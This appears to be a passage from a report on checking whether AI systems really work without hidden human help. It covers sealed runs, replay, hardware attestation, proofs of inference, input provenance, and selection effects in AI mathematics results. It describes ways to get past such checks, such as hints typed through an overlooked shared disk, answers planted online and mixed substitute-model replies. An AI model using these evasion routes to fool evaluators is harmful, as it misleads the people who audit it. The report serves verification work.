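Trade secrecy can justify not publishing the automation rate, but not withholding it from someone who is asked to pay for the company's automation and is willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. It is also hard to see how the existence of a call centre could be a trade secret. Prosecutors allege that Saniger cited trade secrecy to conceal Nate's automation rate, so an investor who hears this excuse should ask exactly what a competitor could do with the information.

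If the company still doesn't want the investor to see its records, the two can hire a third party they both trust, such as an accounting firm working with a software specialist. The investor writes the questions and approves the choice of firm. The firm reads the logs on the company's premises, draws its own sample, and compares it with the payroll and access lists. It can work with customers' names removed, because it doesn't need to know who placed an order to check whether a person changed it.

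The investor then receives only a short report, which should give:

- the period, the number of tasks and the kinds of helper counted
- the size of the sample and the number of interventions in it
- the upper bound that follows
- every record the firm asked for and did not get

The last item keeps the company from narrowing the inspection without the investor's knowledge. The firm also has to take its data directly from the company's systems rather than rely on documents prepared by the chief executive, as Kubient's auditor did.

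Outside checks of this kind can stop a deal. Rocket.new, an Indian company whose software builds apps from plain-language descriptions, announced in November 2026 that it would close. Faisal (2026), in *Rocket.new to Shut Down on December 31 After $40-50 Million Fundraise Collapses*, reports that the accounting firm EY had found revenue far below what the company claimed. EY's reported findings were about sales rather than autonomy, but a firm with that kind of access could also count human interventions.

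A company may refuse even a confidential inspection because it is disorganised or afraid of a leak, so a refusal doesn't show that it uses hidden workers. The investor can still base its offer on the assumption that people do all the work. If a clerk costs $5 an hour and needs three minutes for an order, that assumption adds 25 cents to the cost of every order. The company can remove this amount from the calculation by opening its logs.

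## Running the system where nobody can help it

Company records are useful only if the company kept them honestly. An evaluator can rely on them much less by doing a sealed run, which means closing every channel through which a person could help the system and recording any channel that has to stay open. If the system still does the job, people weren't doing it. A dinner-ordering app that relied on forty clerks, for example, would stop taking orders once it was disconnected from the network.

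A sealed run has seven steps:

1. The developer freezes the model and its scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Both sides calculate a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The evaluator installs the frozen copy on machines that only the evaluator's staff can log in to.
3. The evaluator cuts the network connection, or sends all traffic through one gateway that records it.
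4. Only then does the evaluator write the tasks.
5. The evaluator fixes the time limit, the number of attempts and the scoring rules before starting.
6. The evaluator keeps the full log, with the text of every input and output.
7. The evaluator reruns a random sample of the tasks on another machine.

The tasks have to come after the freeze because a frozen package can contain human work. A developer who knew the tasks in advance could store a person's answers in the package, and the software could look them up offline.

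So that the run can be repeated, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends preserving the exact versions of the model and its software, the hardware, the text-generation settings, the requests, the scoring rules and hashes of the raw files. The evaluator should also send a hash of the log to an outsider every few minutes. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a study of AI personas, came with a package that lets anyone replay 4,916 of its runs. The paper acknowledges that the package cannot prove that nobody changed the data before the researchers sealed it.

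A rerun rarely gives identical results, so the evaluator has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. If the system's true success rate were 80 per cent, it would solve 15 or fewer of 30 repeated tasks in only about one in 4,000 reruns. A result that low would suggest that something in the original run, possibly human help, was missing from the rerun.

Many systems need access to the outside world. To test a shopping agent, for example, the evaluator has to put copies of a few shop websites on the sealed network. The evaluator can then give the sealed copy of the agent and the developer's ordinary service the same tasks on the same copied websites. If the service completes 95 per cent of the tasks and the sealed copy completes 40 per cent, the service relies heavily on something outside the package. It may be a clerk or only a database that the developer forgot to include, but the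 developer now has to identify it.

### Contests without an internet connection

ARC Prize, a foundation that holds contests for programs that solve puzzles made of coloured grids, already follows most of this procedure. Teams submit their programs to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, which runs them on private tasks without internet access. Teams must publish their code before they receive their official scores.

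Without the ban on internet access, a team could probably have won by sending the puzzles to a few ordinary people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two testers from the general public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set for the 2025 contest. The best of the 1,455 teams solved 24 per cent of the private tasks.

The teams made 15,154 entries, about ten each, which gave them many chances to pick a lucky result. But according to ARC Prize, the public standings during the contest were based on different tasks from those that decided the prize. A team that kept the version with the best public score was therefore not picking it for a lucky result on the prize tasks.

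The same rules keep out the best-known commercial models, such as GPT and Claude, because they run on their developers' servers and a program without internet access can't use them. The contest also limits hardware and computing, and the winning entry in 2025 cost only $0.20 per task. The contest's results are therefore good evidence of what small, cheap programs can do without live help, but not of what the largest models can do. ARC Prize tests those models on an open leaderboard that lifts the limits on computing and internet access. The organisers then have to trust that only a model answers their requests.

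A company whose product is its code also has a lot to lose by publishing it. It could instead give its package to one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator could publish only the score.

### Robots and cars with the radio link cut

Hidden help usually reaches a robot by radio. Jamming the signal is illegal in many countries, but the evaluator can remove the antenna or SIM card, or test the robot in a hall that blocks radio signals. The developer's staff should stay out of the robot's sight and hearing, because they could also guide it with gestures.

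Some robots do much of their computing on distant servers, so cutting the link would disable the robot even if nobody was steering it. The evaluator can move those servers into the hall or, if that is impossible, record the traffic. Steering a robot's 30 joints with 50 two-byte updates per joint each second takes 3,000 bytes a second. If only a few hundred bytes reach the robot in ten minutes, nobody is controlling its joints that way. But a person could still send a short instruction such as "use the left hand", which takes 17 bytes, so the evaluator also has to be able to read the messages.

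When a driverless car loses contact with its remote staff, pulling over may be the safest course, because they can talk to passengers, deal with the police and advise the software at a confusing junction. Stopping therefore doesn't show that a person was driving. How the car stops is better evidence, because a car that steers itself can still finish its turn and find a safe place, while one under direct remote control may have to brake where it is.

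On a closed track, with a safety driver on board, the evaluator can keep a self-driving car's remote link working while blocking any help sent through it. A relay passes only the emergency stop command and the regular signal that the car's software uses to check the link. If the car then finds its way around a row of traffic cones, no remote assistant suggested the path. On a public road, cutting off the support staff could endanger people, so recording their messages is better.

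Even a stop command can help a robot. An assistant who stops it just before every mistake, then lets it start again, can make it look much more reliable than it is. The evaluator should log every stop and count the attempt as a failure, as Figure did in its tests in 30 homes.

### When the developer keeps the model

Developers of the largest commercial models seldom let outsiders take a copy, so the evaluator can instead supervise a run on the developer's premises. The evaluator's staff bring the tasks, calculate the hash with their own software, watch an engineer disconnect the machines, and stay until the run ends. They have to inspect the hardware carefully, since a small wireless card could restore the connection.

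A cheaper arrangement is to run the scaffold and tools on the evaluator's machines and send the developer only the requests meant for the model. A hidden operator could then help only by writing or changing the model's replies. Fast replies leave little time for this, but an operator could still add a sentence to a slow reply or have a chatbot do the writing.

The evaluator wants evidence that the declared model wrote the replies. Most research on this problem concerns providers that save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how such a provider can evade a test, for example by recognising the test questions or by mixing replies from both models.

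TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) to detect such mixtures from text alone. The auditor needs a copy of the declared model, so the method suits models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service and uses the copy to calculate how improbable each reply is:

> score = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

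Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy assigns to the words. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for that shift. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts the declared model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

In simulated audits of 26 apparently honest services, no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the replies, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But under ordinary user settings, the method never detected one substitute, a deployment of the model's previous release, when it wrote a tenth of the replies, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it wrote a quarter. The replies for each audit cost less than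 16 cents.

These results are discouraging for anyone looking for a hidden operator. The lowest substitution rate tested was 5 per cent, but an operator who rewrites one decisive reply in 200 changes only half a per cent of replies. Identifying the model is also uncertain. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which audited 24 of unofficial resellers' endpoints, treats a match with a model's behavioural fingerprint as evidence of its identity, not proof.

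### Replaying a run that varies

A much stronger check is to repeat the model's computation from the logged inputs, but the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that this happens even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at that setting produced 80 different outputs.

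The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100 after each step, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order in which graphics chips add numbers depends on the hardware and on how many other requests they are handling. A tiny difference in the result can change one token, and every later token is then based on different text.

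Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking one token at a time. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The verifier feeds the provider's finished text into a trusted copy of the model and calculates which token the model should have chosen at each position. The verifier always continues from the provider's text, so one harmless mismatch doesn't affect later checks. Over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly.

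With 300 tokens, this method distinguished the declared model almost perfectly from a version with weights compressed to four bits. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one of the three models in the study, the smallest changes were hard to tell from harmless differences between machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings and software faults, not human edits, but an edit would probably show up too. Suppose an operator inserts a sentence of 20 tokens, and ten of them differ from what the model should have chosen. If 2 per cent of tokens mismatch by chance, independently of one another, the chance of ten or more mismatches in 20 is below one in 100 billion. Over a run of 5,000 tokens, however, the same edit would raise the mismatch rate only from 2 to 2.2 per cent, so the evaluator has to examine short stretches of text as well as the total.

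A related method would miss the edit. Some systems save a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which the verifier later recomputes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, run the model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint, so the fingerprint shows that the model processed the text but not that it generated it.

In a sealed run, the evaluator can remove much of the variation by keeping the hardware and software the same. *ReplayAudit* (2026) did this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and reproduced all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method added 9 to 11 per cent to the computing time per step. Where exact reproduction isn't feasible, *IMMACULATE* (2026) checks whether the numbers behind each choice stay within a permitted distance of a reference model's.

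### Attestation by secure hardware

Replay needs a trusted copy of the model, but attestation lets the developer keep the only copy. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware that only certain software ran on it. It relies on a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter while a program is running.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure. When the program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the code and settings it has loaded. The evaluator sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the hash and the number together, using a key that the evaluator can trace to the manufacturer. The evaluator then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software the developer declared. Because the random number is new each time, the developer can't reuse a signature from an earlier,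 honest run.

Large models run mainly on graphics chips, so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the Intel processor and the Nvidia graphics chips each supply a signed report. The hardware encrypts data passing between them, and the graphics chips release the session keys only after all the reports pass verification. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside such hardware, which would protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test data.

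The evaluator still has to trust the chip manufacturer. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that somebody could steal the manufacturer's keys, find a flaw in the chip's built-in software, or extract secrets by measuring side effects such as timing. A large model runs on many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a report from one of them may not give an auditor enough information.

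A more basic problem for an autonomy claim is that the hash covers the software at the start but not the messages that reach it later. If the scaffold contains a function that fetches advice from a server, the chip's report that the declared software ran will be accurate even if a person is typing the advice. Someone the evaluator trusts has to read the code behind the hash and look for such functions.

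### Proofs of inference

A developer can also prove mathematically that a model computed an answer, without relying on a chip manufacturer. Inference is the work a model does to produce a reply, and a zero-knowledge proof of it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the computation was correct. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) sets out the exchange between provider and user, which works like this:

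1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The user sends a request, and the provider's computer runs the model and keeps the intermediate numbers.
3. Proving software expresses the run as equations that hold only if every step was correct. It combines them so that checks at random points would expose a false step with near certainty.
4. The provider sends the answer with the proof. The user checks it against the commitment and the request, without needing the weights.

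These proofs have become much faster to produce. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company and its collaborators tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it processes requests in batches of 24.

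Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the other costs of FlashProve. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports those of a second system, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024:

| System | Model size | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
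| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times ordinary use | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, so an evaluator could afford to have every step of a short run proved. But each proof reveals a little about the weights because Sable is not zero-knowledge, so the system is suitable mainly for models whose weights are already public.

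A buyer also needs to know how much of a reply the proof covers. Solberg notes that under FlashProve's default policy, a proof checks only the next token after the text so far. An operator could have written the text before it. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it ends.

Systems that check random samples need less computation but can miss edits. At its default settings, FlashProve-Next accepts a reply even if the provider has substituted just under half of its tokens. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that swap in a cheaper model, which it does, but it could miss a decisive hint, which may be only 20 tokens long. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

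Proofs also need exact whole-number arithmetic, while most models run on rounded decimals. Sable therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Its converted 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions. An evaluator who wants proofs should freeze and test the converted version. If a developer runs the ordinary model and afterwards proves a run of the converted one, the proof does not cover the ordinary model's run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a proof of a replay is not evidence that an earlier run took place.

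### Who typed the hint?

Replay, attestation and proofs of inference can show that a model produced an output from an input, but not who wrote the input.

Suppose an evaluator tests a programming agent on the developer's premises. An online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the agent has two hours to find out why. The agent calls the model 40 times and makes no progress in the first 22 calls. On the 23rd, it opens checkout.py, which now contains a comment: "Retry sends a new payment ID, so the bank sees two orders." The model reads the comment, corrects the code and passes every test.

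An operator typed that comment into the file a minute earlier, through a shared disk that the evaluator had overlooked. The operator did the difficult part, and the model did the rest. By Sable's figures, at 4,096 tokens per call, the developer could still produce valid proofs of all 40 calls in about an hour for $2.56.

| Check | Result for the 23rd call |
|---|---|
| Test for a substituted model | Passes, because the declared model wrote the reply |
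| Replay from the logged input | Passes, because the comment is in the input |
| Attestation of the model's machine | Passes, because the software is unchanged |
| Proof of inference | Passes, because the computation is correct |
| Record of where each part of the input came from | Fails, because the comment has no permitted source |

To detect hints from a person, the log must record a source for every part of the model's input, and the evaluator must be able to rebuild the input from those sources. The permitted sources are the frozen instructions, the evaluator's task, the model's earlier outputs, and the results of tools inside the sealed system. Any input that can't be traced to one of these counts as human help until the developer shows otherwise.

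To apply the rule, the evaluator restores the disk to its state at the start of the run, repeats the agent's first 22 steps and opens checkout.py. The comment isn't there, so it came from somebody or something other than the agent's commands. The evaluator can stop counting the task as unaided without finding out who or what wrote the comment.

Hashes alone would not reveal the operator's comment. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that records the time of each model call with hashes of the prompt and the response, and by default doesn't store the text. Omitting the text protects private data, and the hashes expose later tampering. But the comment was already in the prompt when the tool would have calculated the hash, so the hash would match. The evaluator needs the full text of the prompts and responses and a copy of every file the agent could read.

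The evaluator's own software also has to record the source of each input. If the developer's scaffold recorded it, the scaffold could label a hint typed by a person as a search result. *Humanly* (2026) applies the same principle to students and other writers who use AI, in that the platform rather than the writer should provide the evidence of how a text was produced.

Web access makes the rule harder to apply. An operator who knows the task can post the answer on a page that the agent is likely to find, and the log will correctly list the web as the source. FlashProve-Next proves that a provider used the hidden instructions it had committed to, but Song explicitly does not cover whether outside tools return true results. The evaluator can prevent planted answers by giving the agent a copy of the web from before anyone wrote the tasks. If the agent needs live pages, the evaluator should save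 each one and check when it first appeared. A tool that sends questions to the developer's server needs the same treatment as the model, since the server may pass the questions to a person.

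## Counting help given before and after the run

A system can prove a theorem without human intervention during the run and still owe much of the result to people. Somebody may have put a hint in the question, built the scaffold specifically for that test, or discarded 59 bad proofs and published the sixtieth. The log of the successful run would show no intervention in any of these cases.

Mathematics is a good field for measuring human help given before and after a run because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, and because several groups published their prompts, costs and methods in 2026.

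### Hints in the question

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posted ten research questions whose answers they knew but had never put online. They wanted to learn whether AI systems could solve such questions "without an expert in the loop" (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). A second batch of ten followed in June (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

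Even the wording of a question can help a system. On Problem 1 of the second batch, the system Momus tried to prove that the answer was no when it was yes, and the referees rejected its solution. A prompt that began "prove that" instead of "is it true that" would have prevented this mistake. People lose time in the same way. Those who wrote Problem 7 spent two to three hours trying to prove a related claim, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

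A hint can also contain most of the solution. According to its authors, the proof for Problem 9 depends on a "trick" from one author's doctoral research, and the rest isn't too long once the ingredients are in place. A prompt that named the trick would have supplied much of the proof before the run began.

The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro contained instructions to give a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations and to work very hard, but no mathematics. The organisers used the same words for all ten problems, so the prompt couldn't contain a hint for any one of them. An evaluator can check for hints by comparing a developer's prompts across tasks and asking about any text, apart from the question itself, that appears in only one prompt.

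People also decide which problems a system attempts. The First Proof contributors first tried their problems on several models, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. This selection made the test harder. A company looking for something to announce has an incentive to choose problems that make the test easier. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this bias by testing models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians.

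### One success in sixty attempts

If a system solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A system that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. A company that publishes only the successful attempt can therefore make a system that fails 19 times in 20 look reliable. The same arithmetic applies if the company tries 60 different problems once each and announces the one it solved.

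Repeated attempts don't always help this much. If 5 per cent is the average success rate over 100 problems, the system may solve five of them every time and the other 95 never, in which case 60 attempts at each would still solve only five. To show whether this is happening, the developer has to report the number of attempts and successes for each problem.

Whether selecting among attempts counts as human help depends on who or what does the selecting. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If the system sends each attempt to a proof checker and stops at the first one that passes, it has solved the problem alone, after an average of 20 attempts. Somebody still has to state the problem in the checker's formal language, and a mistake there could turn a hard question into an easy one. If an expert has to write that statement for each new problem,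 the record should include that work as help before the run.

Without a checker, an expert has to read the proofs to find the correct ones. About three of the 60 would be correct, so an expert reading them in order would get through about 20 before finding one. At two hours each, that would take a 40-hour working week. A customer without the expert could not tell which of the 60 plausible proofs were correct, so the expert is part of the system that produced the result.

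Some developers have a second AI read the drafts. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with three parts. The first writes a solution, the second checks it for errors and the third revises it, until the second approves or the attempts run out. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60 per cent of the problems, and more than 82 per cent of those solutions were correct. Nobody had to choose among drafts, but a user who needed certainty would still have had to check the answers.

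An AI verifier is less useful when correct proofs are rare. Suppose it approves 90 per cent of correct proofs and only 5 per cent of wrong ones. If three of 60 attempted proofs were correct, it would approve on average 2.7 correct proofs and 2.85 wrong ones. About half of the approved proofs would be wrong, so the user would need the expert again.

Experts can also measure a system's performance without helping it, if they mark every answer and the developer publishes all the marks. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AI screened the answers and searched the literature before human experts judged what remained. The experts confirmed four new solutions that Aletheia had found autonomously. Because the developer also published the total, readers can work out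 that these were about 0.6 per cent of the problems. But anyone using Aletheia to find those four solutions would have needed similar experts, so Google DeepMind calls the evaluation "semi-autonomous".

### What First Proof's entrants disclosed

Anyone could work on First Proof's first batch of questions for about a week. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but enforced no rules and graded no solutions. In their own trials, they had given each system one attempt per question, though they expected they could get better answers by going back and forth with it.

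OpenAI, which entered an unreleased model, said that its staff had supplied no proof ideas but had asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. Staff had also moved text manually between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems had picked the best of a few attempts by human judgement. OpenAI disclosed this help, but it could still have made a large difference. An expert's comment can reveal which step is weak. If a model succeeds in 40 per cent of independent attempts, someone who can recognise a correct proof has a 78 per cent chance of finding one among three attempts.

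For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. They started each academic team's program on a new cloud machine, gave it the ten problems and allowed no further interaction. Each system had 24 hours, and its developers had to let First Proof publish the output, logs and code. About 30 mathematicians then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

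"Near-guaranteed" is a fair description. The programs had internet access and sent their requests to models on the developers' own servers, where the organisers couldn't see who or what answered. The organisers also helped by fixing minor formatting errors where they could. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. A log should give the reason for each rerun, because a rerun after a crash adds no mathematical help but a rerun after a wrong answer is a second attempt.

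On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade. This score counts only the best result on each problem, which referees had to identify. On Problem 3, for example, they passed the solution from ProofCouncil, a system built mainly at ETH Zürich, and rejected those from ChatGPT and a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The UCLA solution relied on a false claim attributed to published work. A user who ran all the systems would have needed the referees' expertise to know which solution to trust.

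The referees also found human work that the systems had not credited. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof from a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, and one of them followed parts of his paper line by line without citing it. Schwartz didn't help with the run, and his published paper can be reused on any number of later tasks. For the purposes of an autonomy claim, the systems therefore worked alone, although they didn't invent the method.

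### Scaffolds built for one test

ProofCouncil and the UCLA system were harnesses, First Proof's word for scaffolds, and both relied mainly on the model that OpenAI had entered by itself. The organisers concluded that academic teams can build harnesses that improve on a model's mathematics, at a substantial price. ChatGPT alone cost $117 for the ten problems, ProofCouncil $3,186 and the UCLA harness $4,799. Harnesses can also malfunction, and the Princeton team behind Momus reported that a fault in the program had corrupted at least four of its calls.

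Feng and colleagues suggest one reason such software helps. When they separated a model's final answer from its earlier reasoning and added well-chosen prompts, the model found errors it had missed while writing. Engineers set this up once, and Aletheia uses it on every problem.

The dispute over scaffolds is sharper when engineers adapt one to a particular test. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A model might score 100 per cent with a setup that engineers have adapted to the test, but 70 per cent with the standard setup.

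One can reasonably argue that the adaptation isn't help. No human touches the controls during the games, and customers also use a model through software its developer designed for it. If the standard setup handles memory or messages in a way that doesn't suit a model, a low score may reflect the setup more than the model.

On the other hand, the test is meant to measure how a system handles something unfamiliar, and engineers who know the format of the games can do some of that work in advance. A tailored setup also makes scores hard to compare. If one model gets a perfect score with a tailored setup and a rival scores 80 per cent with the standard one, the scores don't show which would do better if both had tailored setups.

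As in the test at the start of this report, work counts as human help if people must repeat it for each new task. An evaluator could freeze the adapted setup and run it on games written after the freeze, with different kinds of rules. If the model still scored near 100 per cent, the setup would be a reusable part of the product. If the score fell to about 70 per cent until engineers revised the setup, their revisions would be help. In either case, the 100 per cent would be the score of the model and the adapted setup together, and a company that advertised it should give the 70 per cent as well.

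### Autonomy levels for mathematical results

Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose grading AI-assisted mathematics on two scales. One classifies the work as "primarily human", "human-AI collaboration" or "essentially autonomous". The other grades the mathematics from Level 0 (negligible novelty) to Level 4 (a landmark breakthrough).

Without the second scale, the four Erdős solutions would sound more impressive than they were. The problems had been open for years, but Google DeepMind places three of the solutions at Level 0 and one at Level 1 (minor novelty). The company left out a fifth problem, posed in 1980, after finding that it was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school mathematics team.

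Aletheia's best autonomous result is at Level 2, which means publishable research. It concerns eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had calculated some of them but didn't know how to find them all. They had submitted the problem of finding one family, whose answer they knew, to an internal Google DeepMind benchmark. No model could solve it at first, but a later one did, with a proof the mathematicians preferred to their own. This encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem, which it solved without human intervention, using methods from a field the mathematicians didn't know well.

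The claim of autonomy covers the mathematics between the question and the proof. Before the run, people formulated the problem and had good reason to think a model might solve it. Afterwards, a human author wrote the final paper from Aletheia's output. Feng and colleagues disclose all of this, and they propose "human-AI interaction cards" to document the collaboration behind each result. They also published their prompts and the model's outputs, which are much more useful to an evaluator than the label "essentially autonomous".

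Labels are especially unreliable when they come from different scales:

| Source | Level | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 2 | The result is publishable, whoever produced it |
| *AutoResearch AI* (2026) | L2 | AI carries out substantial work and people verify it |
| *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) | Level 4, its highest | AI works for hours or days, with people reviewing and redirecting it from time to time |
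| *ZGCM-1* (2026) | L4, its second highest | AI plans and carries out work within goals that people set |

A developer whose staff correct the system every few hours could truthfully claim the highest level of autonomy on one of these scales. A single level may also not fit a whole project. In *ZGCM-1*, a report on a model built with help from AI, the main contributors rated AI's autonomy at L4 for running experiments but only L2 for designing the model's architecture. They concluded that it was better to rate each task separately.

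### The elliptic-curve seeds

A correct answer doesn't show that a machine found it alone, so the two claims need separate checks. A discovery from October 2026 is an example. Elliptic curves are equations that websites and software use for digital signatures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for the standard American curves without saying where they came from, and some people feared a hidden weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal version of its model Claude had worked out the seeds' origin. They came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock.

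*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports that Claude guessed that the NSA had used a standard generator from the 1990s and wrote a program to look for its traces. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This pattern is typical of one such generator and would occur by chance about once in 5,810 cases. Claude then ran the generator backwards and arrived at times between May 1997 and April 1998.

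Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to test it. He reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) that the generator does produce the published seeds at those times. He estimates that someone who could choose any second in 1997 or 1998 would have had about 30 bits of freedom, or roughly a billion possible seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so the chance that an unrelated seed would be among that billion by coincidence is about 1 in 2¹³⁰.

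His program would print the same seeds whether Claude had worked alone, an engineer had suggested the generator, or a person had done everything by hand. Reproducing the result shows it is right, but not how much people helped. To find that out, an outsider would need the first prompt, every later message, the number of runs and a list of the other puzzles Anthropic's staff had tried.

Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that the employee who posed the problem didn't mention in the prompt the popular theory that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Claude then solved the problem in under 30 minutes. Owen writes that earlier searchers, including other Anthropic employees, had followed that theory and found nothing. Leaving out this false lead may have kept Claude from following it too, though the omission isn't a hint in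 the usual sense. An evaluator could measure the effect by running the model several times with the theory in the prompt and several times without it.

Anthropic's headline credits Claude with the discovery, while Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees by name. Both credits may be fair, since people can choose a puzzle, run the model and check its answer without supplying the idea that solves it.

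### Authors and selected papers

Author lists don't show how much humans contributed. Feng and colleagues argue that only humans should sign mathematics papers, because authors are accountable for the contents, including whether the paper credits earlier work properly. The eigenweights paper therefore has a human author, although AI produced all of its mathematics. A paper that lists an AI as its author could still owe its main idea to a person's prompt.

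A disclosure that AI contributed to a paper doesn't show who did what. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case in which AI did much of the discovery and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result. If they only made the argument easier to read, AI still found the proof, even though it didn't write the paper, but if they filled a gap, they helped find the proof. Readers can tell the difference if the researchers publish the system's original output next to the final version.

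Selection matters for AI-written papers too. In March 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that a paper by its AI Scientist system had passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Sakana's staff had given the system the workshop's broad topic, looked through the papers it generated and submitted the three they considered best, of which the reviewers accepted one.

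Sakana acknowledged that workshops of this kind accept 60 to 70 per cent of submissions. At those rates, three ordinary submissions would produce at least one acceptance 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The result shows that the system could write a paper good enough for a workshop, a new ability at the time. It is much weaker evidence about the system's typical paper, because people who could judge quality had already removed the worse papers. A stronger test would submit papers at random, with the organisers' consent, or have the software choose them.

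### A disclosure form

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says, in deliberately vague terms, that some AI tools may soon accomplish some research tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. A useful disclosure names the tools, tasks and fields, and states the expense, the human supervision involved and the success rate.

The count should cover people's time as well as the machine's. Anthropic writes that its model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in "just 60 hours of work". That figure measures the model's effort and is compatible with an expert having spent either ten minutes or ten weeks on the project.

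In First Proof's informal summer round, which was open to anyone, the organisers asked participants for a complete transcript with full details of human involvement, and a record of the resources they used. The form below also records the choice of problem, the number of attempts and the selection of the answer. Its entries describe ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 1 of the second batch.

| Item | Entry |
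|---|---|
| Result | A proof in computability theory |
| System | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting, without a harness |
| Choice of problem | Two mathematicians took it from their own research; several other models had failed to solve it |
| Prompt | The question and a general instruction, identical for all ten problems |
| Attempts at this problem | One |
| Other problems tried | Nine, all with published results |
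| Human help during the run | None under the rules; First Proof ran the test |
| Selection of the answer | None; the only answer went to the referees |
| Changes after the run | First Proof could fix minor formatting errors |
| Check of correctness | Two referees asked for minor revisions because of missing citations |
| Cost of the model | $13 |
| Public evidence | Problem, prompt, solution, log and referees' reports |
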